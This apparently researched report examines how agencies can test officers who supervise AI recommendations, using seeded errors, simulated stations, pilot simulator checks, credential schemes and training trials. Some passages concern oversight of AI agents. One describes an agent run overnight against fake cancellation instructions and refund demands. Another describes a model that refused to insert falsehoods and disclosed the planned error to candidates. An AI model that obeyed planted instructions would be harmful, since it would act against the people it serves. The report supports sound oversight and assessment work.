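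Examiners can estimate a floor before any candidate sits the test by running the easy strategies on the AI many times. The SIAA Standard currently screens each task with five runs, but an AI that fails all five could still have a true pass rate as high as 45%. It takes 29 straight failures to show that the rate is below 10%.

In about 700 trial runs, Peh and colleagues found that a current model handled many of the usual ways of making a task hard. It detected conflicting figures in 10 of 10 runs, and it corrected every error in a draft whenever it also had the source document. Some easy strategies worked better than others. A candidate who pasted the task in and copied the answer failed ten of the first 16 tasks, but the best easy strategy failed in every condition on only three of those ten.

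If an assistant with access to the claim file can reliably find the missing doctor's letter when it corrects a draft, the agency should probably run that check on every file before an officer sees it. Tests of the officer should then focus on the errors that check misses.

Changing the model can change every floor, so Peh and colleagues treat a new model as a new version of the test and re-estimate the floors. Even small edits to a task can matter. When they added six facts to one task, the model went from making its characteristic mistake in nine of ten runs to making it in four of ten. A benefits agency has a similar problem with old practice files. If last year's system skipped scanned attachments and this year's reads them but confuses dates, an officer who passed the test using last year's files has practised looking for a fault the new system doesn't have.

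The SIAA Standard also tests whether candidates understand what they submitted. After a candidate hands in the work, the examiners switch off the AI and ask short questions about the work. An answer is correct if it accurately describes the work, even if the work itself is wrong. For example, an officer might have to state which documents supported a refusal she has just signed, which would be difficult if she had not opened them.

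### Mistakes that good work cannot offset

A total score can hide a dangerous mistake. An officer who catches eleven trivial errors but misses one wrongful refusal that leaves a family without income still has a hit rate of 92%. Peh and colleagues cite data from one medical school where many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety.

They therefore cap a candidate's result on a task if the candidate makes a serious error, however good the rest of the work is. To count as serious, an error must be one the examiner can point to in the finished work or the record of AI use. It must also mislead the recipient or harm or embarrass the organisation, and be one that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. Sending a claimant's medical letter to an unapproved AI tool would count, but a wrong call on an ambiguous rule would not, because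 competent officers sometimes make that error too.

Strict grading rules can accidentally fail competent people. In one trial of the grading, each skill area had a single task, and one careless mistake in it was enough to fail the whole test. With two shorter tasks per area, a careless mistake no longer failed the area, but leaking private information still did. Verí also considers automatic-fail rules for workplace tests, but first calls for evidence on how many competent people they would fail and how many incompetent people they would pass.

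So far the evidence for the SIAA design comes from simulation. A simulated candidate copied the AI's answer in 155 graded runs, and only one run reached the passing standard. All the runs used one model, and nobody has yet compared scores with supervisors' judgements of real work. The test also deliberately supplies every fact that a task requires, so it doesn't measure knowledge of the job. That makes sense for measuring how well people use AI in general, but a benefits officer who passed would still need to show that she knows what counts as good cause for leaving a job.

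### Planting errors

Examiners need files on which they know the AI is wrong. They can collect real mistakes that came to light on appeal, but those will only be the mistakes that claimants noticed. They can also seed errors by altering a correct AI output.

Seeding errors makes the test much shorter. If a system is wrong in one case out of ten, an officer has to decide about 200 ordinary files to encounter 20 errors. If the examiner seeds errors in half the files, the officer needs to decide only 40. At ten minutes a file, that reduces the test from more than 33 hours to less than seven.

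A high proportion of errors in a test also changes how a sensible candidate behaves. If half the recommendations are wrong, she should override on much weaker evidence than at work, where nine in ten are right, so her threshold in the test is a poor guide to her threshold at work. Her sensitivity should in theory carry over better, because *d′* does not depend on how common errors are, although she may read more carefully if she expects many errors. To measure both, an agency could estimate sensitivity with a short test containing many errors, and estimate the threshold by occasionally seeding errors in ordinary work.

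Airports already test screeners during ordinary work. A threat-image-projection system adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of real passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice, and their managers would have little evidence of how well they detect threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems, and that they are also used to identify officers who detect too few threats. However, some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective because screeners may learn to recognise the fakes instead of the weapons.

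Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests something similar for people who review AI decisions. *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to ensure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. A benefits agency that did this on live claims would have to stop every seeded refusal before it reached the claimant. If it wants staff to regard the practice as fair, it should also tell them that seeding happens, though not when.

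Producing a believable error takes some care. When Peh and colleagues instructed their model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained the refusal to the candidate, which revealed the planned error. They now let the model write an honest draft and have a program insert the error. The program either adds something the source does not contain or leaves out something that matters, such as the doctor's letter. Published studies have found both types of error to be common in AI summaries.

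A test also needs correct outputs that look wrong. If every surprising recommendation is a seeded error, candidates who override anything surprising will score very well. For this reason, Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the false ones. In the benefits test, one file might contain a refusal that seems harsh but correctly applies an unusual rule.

### Simulated stations

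Medical schools have a well-established way to observe people working under controlled conditions, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, which studies the use of AI to mark OSCEs, describes the usual format. Candidates move through a series of timed stations and perform a clinical task at each while an examiner observes. Often an actor plays the patient and is trained to do so in the same way for every candidate.

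An examiner could adapt this for supervisors by adding an AI recommendation to each station. At one station, an actor playing the claimant mentions a back injury that the AI summary omits. At another, the recommendation is correct but the claimant argues angrily against it. At a third, the medical letter has no date, and the officer should telephone a senior colleague and explain the doubt. This last station tests escalation, which is hard to judge on paper because it depends largely on what the officer tells the colleague.

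Stations are expensive, and a few are not enough to judge an individual. Peh and colleagues cite research showing that performance on one practical task only weakly predicts performance on another. An officer who handles the back injury well may do badly with a dispute about working hours. If one station has a reliability of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means no random error, ten similar stations have a combined reliability of about 0.71 under the standard formula. An employer with a small budget might do better with many short paper files and two or three stations for conversation and escalation.

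Examiners must also choose between a live AI and recorded recommendations. A live system shows candidates how the tool really behaves, but it gives different candidates different answers, which adds luck to the scores. Recorded recommendations give everyone the same errors. They would suit a benefits officer's job well, since she mostly receives a finished recommendation and cannot discuss it with the system.

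### Supervising AI agents

The methods described so far suit systems that produce one output at a time. An AI agent might instead request missing documents, write to the claimant, update the record and prepare a payment, all before an officer looks at the case. The officer can still stop the payment but cannot take back a letter the agent has already sent.

Verí noted that no validated test covers all the skills needed to supervise an agent. The supervisor has to limit the agent's access, check its reports of finished work, and notice when new information has made the approved plan wrong. After a failure, she has to decide whether to let the agent continue, return to an earlier state, start again or escalate.

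Some existing work covers parts of this list. Verí cites metrics of human-agent teamwork that researchers developed in games, and scenario questions from the Navy robotics course. He suggests a future test that would involve changing one fact while the agent is working and watching what the candidate does about the plan, the evidence and the agent's authority. He says this design still needs validation.

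Supervision is hard to test when an agent behaves well, because the supervisor has nothing to correct. Peh and colleagues ran an agent overnight on a stream of messages that included demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. It made no improper refunds or cancellations, even when its own instructions were a single line. Careful and careless supervisors would have had the same results that night. An examiner therefore has to plant faults in the agent's work and record whether and when the candidate intervenes. The timing matters because a candidate who catches a wrong address after the letter has gone out has detected the error too late to prevent the harm.

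### Checklists and tests of performance

Regulators and employers could avoid most of this trouble by using a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers what an auditor might ask under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training in the system's capacities and limitations, and whether there is a stop button. The alternative is empirical testing, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

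Checklists are cheap, apply equally to all organisations, and can reveal that an officer has no power to override the system, which skill cannot remedy. Empirical testing needs people who can design studies and interpret the results, and findings from one workplace may not apply in another. It is also unclear when to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. An employer with only three employees might reasonably object that it cannot run such experiments.

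But Officer C could satisfy every item on the checklist. He has heard about automation bias and completed the training, and he has a stop button, which he never presses. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that standard C's oversight is ineffective, because the agency would have made the same 200 decisions without him. Compared with accepting everything, Officer A prevents 42 units of harm and Officer B prevents 28.

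The paper on compliance suggests combining the approaches, for example by testing performance when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This would save money, but it would miss Officer C, whose checklist result is clear. It would be safer to use the checklist everywhere and test performance wherever missed errors do serious harm, starting with a random sample of staff.

Sampling would also help with small numbers. Twenty seeded errors are too few to rank two officers, but ten officers with 20 errors each provide 200, enough for a rough estimate of how many errors the office lets through. The agency could then test whether a new screen or procedure helps before it uses scores to judge individuals.

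Even a well-funded test depends on someone knowing the right answer. Examiners can establish whether a letter predates a resignation, but they will find it harder to decide whether a pattern of refusals is unfair, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. In such cases they can still check whether the officer noticed the pattern and referred it to someone with the authority to investigate.

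## What professional courses and certificates examine

An employer that does not want to build its own work-sample test can rely on an outside credential. A benefits agency could send its officers on a free online course, enter them for a workplace qualification, or hire a manager with a certification in AI governance. To judge what any of these shows about a supervisor, the agency needs to know what candidates do in the assessment.

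### OpenAI's badges and certifications

OpenAI offers two sets of credentials with similar content but different status. OpenAI Academy, the more open programme, began in September 2024. More than 4 million people have engaged with its content, according to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). The courses are free, and most take less than two hours.

Learners earn a badge by completing a course and scoring at least 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions drawn at random from a bank of 50. Anyone who fails can try again with a new selection. OpenAI tells learners that these badges, and the certificates for completing a series of courses, "are not certifications".

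The number of questions affects how likely someone with partial knowledge is to pass. Suppose a benefits officer knows the answers to 30 of the 50 questions and never guesses correctly. She has about a 14% chance of passing a ten-question test. If she can take it up to five times and learns nothing in between, her chance of earning the badge rises to about 53%. With 20 questions, her chance is 2% on one attempt and 9% with up to five. In practice she would probably learn something from each failure, so retakes are good for teaching but make the badge harder to interpret.

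The Academy course closest to supervision is Agents and Workflows, which takes 75 to 90 minutes. It teaches people to delegate tasks to AI agents, set boundaries and checkpoints, and review the results. A course for developers, Evaluate AI Applications, covers building tests and diagnosing failures. That would help an analyst who monitors the whole benefits system more than an officer reviewing a single claim.

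Thirteen of the 14 courses focus on an OpenAI product. An officer whose agency bought its recommendation system from another company would therefore practise mainly on software she doesn't supervise.

When OpenAI launched its first certification courses, it said that people who completed AI Foundations would earn a certification verifying "job-ready AI skills", and that further courses and a hands-on project would lead to a full certification (OpenAI, 2025). The company wants to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Its first pilot partners included Walmart and the office of Delaware's governor.

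As of September 2026, the OpenAI Certified app was open only to invited organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI requires learners to complete surveys before and after the course, as well as a final assessment. Some assessments are role-plays, which produce a score and an AI-generated summary of feedback. A role-play could test supervision quite well if the chatbot presented a plausible but wrong recommendation and the learner had to reject it. OpenAI says its courses teach "safe prompting, verification, and workflow design", but it doesn't mention deliberate errors in its descriptions of the programme.

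OpenAI works with three outside organisations on its certifications. Coursera, an online learning company, hosts the courses, and Credly distributes the digital credentials. The third, ETS, is the American non-profit that runs the TOEFL English test. OpenAI said in 2025 that the three would help its certifications meet high standards of "psychometric rigor", meaning how well a test measures what its designers intend.

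ETS's involvement is a good reason to expect clear questions and a defensible pass mark, but the client chooses what the test measures. If OpenAI wants to know whether people can write good prompts, even an excellent test of that skill will not show whether a benefits officer notices a missing doctor's letter.

### Certifications for governance staff and auditors

IAPP, a non-profit association for privacy and AI governance professionals, runs the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. According to its candidate handbook (IAPP, 2025), the credential shows that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in developing, deploying and managing AI systems. This is an ambitious claim, since candidates earn the credential by passing a written exam.

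The AIGP exam lasts three hours and has 100 multiple-choice questions, some of them about case studies, according to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026). One sample question asks for the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. Another asks which three of five measures a company should track after putting a model into use. The options include data drift, a change over time in the data the model receives.

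A manager who answers that second question correctly knows something useful about running an AI system. The manager may also decide how many files each officer handles and whether an override needs a written explanation, so training managers well could help claimants even if the officers learn nothing. But the exam doesn't show that the manager, or anyone else, can recognise a wrong refusal.

IAPP surveys professionals to decide which topics matter for the exam, then sets the pass mark using trial questions, statistical analysis and a board of experts. It changes about 10% to 15% of the content each year. At that rate, at least 70% of the exam stays the same after two years. This pace is reasonable for general principles but slow for AI products and, recently, for AI law.

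The certification lasts two years. To renew it, holders must earn continuing-education credits (20, according to the study guide) and either pay a maintenance fee or be IAPP members. IAPP awards its certifications "based solely on exam results". This is fairer to newcomers than a subjective review of applications, but it means that IAPP does not consider how candidates perform at work. Another IAPP title, Fellow of Information Privacy, does require three years of work in privacy and three peer references.

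ISACA, an international association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, offers auditors a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). At launch, the credential was open only to people who already held one of three audit or accounting qualifications, but ISACA has since updated the prerequisites.

ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives AI governance and risk 33% of the exam, AI operations 46%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%. One of the seven topics under operations is "supervision of AI solutions", for example their outputs, impacts and decisions. If the seven topics carried equal weight, about six of the 90 questions would concern supervision.

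Candidates have two and a half hours, an average of 100 seconds per question. Each question has four options and one best answer, and ISACA doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. The exam can test whether candidates know what an auditor should do next about a supervisor who approves every recommendation, but it doesn't give them time to read a claim file that takes ten minutes.

This limitation matters less for auditors than for supervisors. ISACA expects candidates to be able to evaluate "the design and effectiveness of controls specific to AI", and a benefits officer who checks AI recommendations is one of those controls. A good auditor might ask the officer's agency how many deliberately planted errors its officers catch and, if it hasn't counted, why not. The auditor could do this well without being able to find the errors.

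### Qualifications for beginners

NCFE launched two workplace AI qualifications in 2026, both at Level 2, which is equivalent to good passes in the exams that pupils in England take at 16. Onrec reports that they cover AI literacy, practical use, ethics, responsible use and critical evaluation.

Of the topics listed, critical evaluation is the most relevant to supervision. NCFE's Gray Mytton also wants formal learning to include chances to explore tools and test ideas, so that people understand where they still need human judgement. But the list does not include escalating a doubtful case or overriding a recommendation. A general qualification could teach escalation without much difficulty, since almost every workplace has someone more senior to ask, but overriding a recommendation depends on the authority and rules of a particular job.

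The European Commission has begun work on an AI literacy certificate for successful 15-year-old students (Euronews, *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students*, 2026). It would award the first certificates in the 2027–28 school year (Loupia, *L'Union européenne prépare un certificat sur l'IA pour les élèves*, 2026). Students would learn how AI works, how to check its output and when to switch it off.

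The Commission can draw on the European framework for schools. According to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, the framework complements a planned assessment of media and AI literacy in PISA 2029, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. Because a certificate attests to one pupil's competence, it needs a more precise test of each pupil than PISA, which compares school systems.

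Knowing when to switch AI off is a good habit for a teenager using a chatbot, but switching off the system in a benefits office is a bigger decision because it could delay every claim in the queue.

The UK AI Council published draft pathways for certifying AI competency and invited comments until 20 November 2026 (Kennedy, 2026, *AI Literacy Review*).

### Medicine, law and hospitals

Professions that already regulate their members could add supervision of AI to existing training. Vaishya and Vaish's proposed curriculum for orthopaedic surgeons comes closest to this, because it includes a simulation in which trainees accept or override AI advice. An examiner could add deliberate errors to the simulation without changing its format. So far, surgeons do not have to complete the proposed curriculum to qualify.

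Lawyers in most American states must take continuing-education courses to keep their licences. In 2016 Florida became the first state to require courses in technology, when its supreme court set the requirement at three hours in every three-year cycle. Courses on either AI or data security can count towards the three hours. Lawyers earn the credit by completing approved courses, without sitting an exam.

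Florida lawyers have a duty to supervise AI. In 2024 the Florida Bar advised them to review a generative AI tool's work much as they would a paralegal's. After a one-hour lecture on this duty, a lawyer would know that invented citations are a danger. To test whether the lawyer catches them, a law firm could give the lawyer a draft brief to check, with one invented case among twenty real ones.

Hospitals can also seek recognition for the whole organisation. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include monitoring quality, reporting safety events, and educating and training staff. The two organisations announced that a voluntary certification would follow.

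This type of certification assesses the hospital, so it could cover things that no individual exam can, such as whether radiologists have somewhere to report a faulty system and whether anyone acts on their reports. But a patient can't infer from it that the radiologist reading their scan would reject a wrong AI finding, because a hospital with sound procedures can still employ someone who agrees with everything the AI finds.

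### The schemes side by side

The table sets out how the organisations describe their schemes. A dash marks a point that the descriptions discussed above leave open.

| Scheme | What the holder is said to be able to do | Questioning, escalating, overriding | Form of assessment | Wrong AI output to judge | Evidence of validity | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Academy badge | Use practical AI skills | Reviewing outputs | 10–20 questions, 80% to pass | None mentioned | None in the course guide | – |
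| OpenAI certification | Use "job-ready AI skills" | Verifying outputs | Final assessment, sometimes a role-play; project for full certification | None mentioned | Promise of rigour, no results in the launch post | – |
| IAPP's AIGP | Ensure safety and trust in AI | Monitoring and governing use | 100 multiple-choice questions | None in the sample questions | Method for the pass mark, no results in the handbook | Two-year term, education credits, fee or membership |
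| ISACA's AAIA | Audit AI and advise on it | Supervision as an audit topic | 90 multiple-choice questions | None mentioned | None in the exam outline | Maintenance requirements |
| NCFE Level 2 | Use AI at work and evaluate it critically | Evaluating outputs | – | – | – | – |
| EU student certificate (planned) | Understand AI, check it, know when to switch it off | Checking outputs, switching off | – | – | Not yet in use | – |
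| Surgical curriculum (proposed) | Use AI accountably and manage without it | Questioning and overriding | Simulation and practice | Possible in the simulation | Not yet in use | – |
| Florida's technology rule | Nothing beyond having taken the courses | Depends on the course | None | None | No exam to validate | Three hours every three years |
| Hospital certification (announced) | Hospital uses AI responsibly | Depends on the hospital | Assessment of the hospital | – | – | – |

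Most of the schemes for individuals teach some form of checking or evaluation as well as how to use AI, but escalation appears in none of the descriptions. Escalation is the easiest of the three to test in a short written exam, since a candidate can read about an undated medical letter and choose whether to accept, override or refer the case. An organisation could add such questions without changing its exam format.

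A course may cover topics that its syllabus doesn't list. An OpenAI role-play may contain wrong outputs, and an AIGP case study may describe a supervisor who should have overridden one. But an employer can't assume so, and should ask to see sample tasks before treating the credential as evidence that its holder can supervise AI-supported decisions.

### What accreditation requires

Employers may look for accreditation, which means that an outside body has checked the certifying organisation. IAPP cites the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for certifying people. The standard covers welders and crane operators as well as office workers, and its procedural requirements are fairly demanding.

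The standard, like the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's guidance, requires a certifying body to start from a study of the job. The standard also requires the body to keep that study up to date. The assessment must match the required competence, give comparable results from one exam to the next and produce valid decisions about who passes. The body must also periodically collect evidence that the exam remains fair, valid and reliable.

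The body must be impartial too. IAPP, which also sells training, keeps its certification and training departments separate for this reason. According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, its trainers know which topics the exam covers but cannot see the tests. Candidates must have a way to appeal, and the body must set rules for renewing and withdrawing certifications.

The *Certified Artificial Intelligence Professional Candidate Handbook* from PECB, a Canadian certification company, allows only people with certifications based on ISO/IEC 17024 to call themselves "certified". It calls others "certificate holders" and says they "are not certified, licensed, accredited, or registered" to work in a particular occupation. Not everyone follows this usage. OpenAI, for example, offers a certification for completing AI Foundations.

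The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditor, accredits four of IAPP's privacy credentials. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* does not list the AIGP among them. According to IAPP's handbook, the AIGP follows the same policies and procedures. That may well be true, but employers have to rely on IAPP's statement rather than an outside check.

Accreditation would still not settle how candidates are tested, which matters most to a benefits agency. ISO/IEC 17024 defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, but it lets the certifying body choose among written, oral, practical and other kinds of exam. Two bodies could therefore certify "supervisors of AI-supported benefit decisions" in very different ways, for example one with 100 multiple-choice questions and the other with 40 claim files containing deliberately inserted errors.

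Both bodies would have to justify their choice. If the job analysis found that officers must catch omissions in AI summaries, the first body would need to explain how its questions measure that ability, and an accreditor might reject a weak explanation. But the standard doesn't require a body to use seeded errors, publish its evidence of validity, or show that people with high scores make better decisions at work.

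The standard also lets certifying bodies choose how holders renew their certificates. A body may require another exam, or accept courses or records of continued work. An officer who passed an exam using last year's benefits system could then renew by attending lectures, without trying to find an error in this year's system.

*Understanding And Assessing Professional Credentials And Training*, a guide from IAPP, suggests asking whether a course merely teaches people to pass the test, and whether the exam assesses "experience and competence, or merely retention of knowledge". Employers can ask these questions themselves, but the second, which also applies to IAPP's own exams, is hard to answer from a brochure.

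### What airline pilots have to do

Airline pilots spend much of their working time supervising automation, since the autopilot usually flies most of the journey. Their licensing tests directly examine whether they can deal with faults. Under European rules, a pilot must pass a check every year to keep the right to fly a particular type of airliner. Airlines must also check their pilots every six months, and one session often counts as both checks.

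The check normally takes place in a simulator that reproduces the cockpit and its movements. While the crew flies, the examiner triggers problems from a control panel. For airliners, the examiner must choose abnormal situations in at least three systems from a list of fifteen. The list includes the autopilot, the navigation computers and the airspeed sensors. Pilots must also fly an approach by hand with one engine out.

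A blocked airspeed sensor is one scenario that tests how pilots supervise automation. The aircraft is on autopilot when one display begins to show a speed that is too high, and the automation may react to the false reading. The pilots have to notice that the displays disagree, disconnect the automation, and set the engine power and nose angle to values they know are safe. They then work through a checklist together and land.

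In 2009 such a fault led to the deaths of all 228 people on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. American regulators later required airline pilots to train in a simulator to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

Unlike the AI credentials, the simulator check requires candidates to respond to a fault as it happens. An AIGP candidate might choose "monitor for data drift" from a list, where the option itself is a hint that something may need monitoring. A pilot in the simulator may get no alert identifying the failed sensor, and has to find the fault among many normal readings, decide whether to trust the automation, take over in time, and complete the task without it. The examiner judges what the pilot does, and a pilot who fails may not fly passengers on that type of aircraft until they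 pass.

For a benefits officer, the nearest equivalent is a work-sample test with errors planted in the AI's recommendations, where she must also decide each claim correctly after overriding the AI. The test should also include claims the AI was right to refuse, because overriding a correct refusal is already a mistake, while a pilot who disconnects a working autopilot can usually continue safely.

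Simulator checks have weaknesses too. An examiner who must choose three systems out of fifteen can leave out the autopilot, so a single check may include no fault in the automation itself. Pilots also know in advance that something will go wrong, and they often have a rough idea of what it will be.

Expecting an emergency can make a large difference to how pilots respond. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three kinds of emergency that appear regularly in training. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were worse and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The researchers suggested that pilots get plenty of practice responding to emergencies but may get little practice recognising them.

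The sample was small, but the finding suggests that examiners testing AI supervision should vary the planted errors and their timing, and include batches with no errors. If the planted error is always a missing medical letter, officers will learn to look for medical letters.

Copying this approach would be less expensive than it first appears. A full flight simulator costs millions because it has to imitate an aircraft, but a benefits officer already works on a screen, so she could be tested on a training copy of her software with altered files. Most of the money would pay for the time experts spend writing the cases and officers spend taking the test.

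### Broad certificates and assessments for one role

The great advantage of a cheap, general certificate is that many people can get it. OpenAI could not have reached millions of learners with individually supervised simulations. Few British businesses have trained most of their staff in AI, so without a general course, many workers may get no course at all.

General courses also give colleagues a common vocabulary. An officer who knows what a hallucination is can report one in words the software supplier understands, and her manager is less likely to dismiss it as a typing error. Governments seem to be persuaded by such reasons. Kennedy reports that Utah's governor has ordered AI training for state workers.

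For someone who has never used AI, an hour learning what it can and can't do is a sensible first step before any assessment of their ability to supervise AI-supported decisions.

A role-specific assessment can cover what general courses have to leave out, such as the rules on leaving a job for medical reasons and how one agency's software tends to behave. It can also test whether an officer knows whom to ask about an undated letter, which varies by office.

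Such assessments have drawbacks. Somebody has to write the files and update them whenever the software or the law changes, and a small employer may be unable to afford that work. A badly made assessment could also be worse than a good general exam, for example if its author misunderstood the benefit rules and failed the officers who knew them.

Some general courses may not be worth even a low price. Kennedy reports that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, has told chief executives to beware of "snake oil" in AI programmes and to work out what their executives need to know. The same advice applies to a benefits agency, since even an excellent course on writing prompts is of little use to officers who never write them.

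An agency can give most staff a short course and test only those who sign AI-supported decisions, for whom relying on the course alone would be risky. Suppose it employs 500 people, of whom 60 sign decisions that an AI system has recommended. A 75-minute course for all 500 takes 625 hours of staff time. A test with 40 files at ten minutes each takes 400 hours for the 60 who sign. Testing all 500 would take more than 3,300 hours, most of it wasted on people who sign no such decisions, such as the receptionist.

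Giving everyone the course and testing every officer who signs would take the agency about 1,025 hours, plus the time to write the files. If it had time for only part of this, the choice should depend on where its mistakes do most harm. Staff who paste claimants' medical records into a public chatbot may need the general course urgently. If officers are approving wrongful refusals, the test is more urgent.

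The general certificate does have one lasting advantage for the officer herself. She can take it with her if she moves to another agency, where her test result would describe how well she supervised a system she no longer uses.

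## Whether AI training and literacy improve supervision

Agencies that pay for AI courses hope their officers will approve fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. To test this, researchers need to randomly assign people to take the course or not, give everyone a mix of correct and wrong AI advice, and count both kinds of mistake. Few experiments do all of this. Some train every participant, and others measure only what people intend to do.

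### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Every doctor had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

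Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions and conventional reference sources. Half the doctors received accurate suggestions for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 55-year-old woman who had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the signals between nerves and muscles. The AI instead suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that the doctors had never received. A doctor could catch this error by comparing the suggestion with the case notes, much as the benefits officer compares a summary with the claim file.

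Doctors offered accurate suggestions scored 84.9% on average on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the planted errors affected only the doctors who consulted it, their average loss was closer to 20 points.

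The trial is good evidence that wrong AI advice can mislead professionals even after a 20-hour course in critical evaluation. An employer therefore can't rely on such a course alone as a safeguard.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial doesn't show how much the training helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost more points, fewer, or the same number. Bihorac makes the same point and describes an American study from 2023 in which 457 clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions.

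The American researchers compared biased advice with no advice, whereas Qazi and colleagues compared partly wrong advice with entirely correct advice. Even a doctor who ignored every planted error in the Qazi study would have missed the help of a correct suggestion. The two figures therefore do not show that training made the Pakistani doctors more gullible.

That help can be large. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors with AI training diagnosed up to six cases each. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Some of the 14-point gap in the later trial may therefore reflect the loss of good advice rather than doctors following bad advice. At least one doctor very likely followed a planted error, but the trial needed a third group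 working without AI to separate the two effects.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, in a reply to the trial, argue that wrong information from any source misleads people. A mistaken note from a colleague would probably also have lowered the doctors' scores. This is a fair objection to citing the trial as proof that people are especially easily misled by machines. But a benefits agency still needs its officers to catch the system's errors, whether or not they would also have believed a human clerk.

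The reply also holds that training should aim at calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is, rather than general suspicion. The earlier trial supports this. The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it, so some of them may have rejected good suggestions or never asked for them. More suspicion would then have lowered their scores further. (The model may also simply have written fuller answers, which a marking scheme tends to reward.)

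Comparing trials gives a more hopeful view of training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) examined whether access to a language model improves doctors' diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access did not improve them significantly, and suggests that the benefits may be greater when doctors also receive AI-literacy training. The large gain among the trained Pakistani doctors fits that suggestion, but the trials used different doctors and health systems, and these differences could explain the gap. Even if training helps doctors benefit from good advice, it might not help them reject bad advice.

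### Deciding at random who is taught

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Nineteen read an explanation of how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then received ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four right and four wrong, and could either accept each answer or reject it and choose their own. Puppart and Aru counted both the wrong answers students accepted and the right answers they rejected.

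| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right advice rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The improvement in the first row could easily be due to chance, because with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The deterioration in the second row is statistically significant (*p* = .025), but its size is also uncertain, from about 2 to 33 points. On these averages, the text made students more likely to reject advice, whether right or wrong, but no better at telling the two apart.

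An employer might still welcome more rejections if the AI is often wrong. Suppose the students' average rates applied to benefits officers, and accepting a wrong recommendation did five times as much harm as overriding a right one. The table shows the total harm per 100 files.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Harm after the introduction | Harm after the AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
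| 10% | 45 | 57 |
| 20% | 71 | 78 |
| 33% | 105 | 105 |
| 50% | 149 | 140 |

In the experiment, where half the advice was wrong, the text would have slightly reduced the harm. In an office whose system is wrong on one file in ten, the same change in behaviour would increase the harm by about a quarter. A course provider that demonstrates its course on mostly wrong outputs could therefore overstate the course's benefit.

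Rejecting wrong advice also did not always lead students to the right answer. Across both groups, they rejected a wrong answer 69 times and solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases. The students in Puppart and Aru's study had nobody to consult, whereas a benefits officer could refer a case.

Taking more time did not reliably help either. The longer students deliberated over advice, the more of it they rejected, whether it was wrong (a correlation of −.41 between time and acceptance) or right (.35 between time and rejection). They may have talked themselves out of good answers, or they may have spent longer on the puzzles they found confusing.

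Students who read the literacy text said they now knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. An employer who judged the text by a feedback form would probably have considered it a success.

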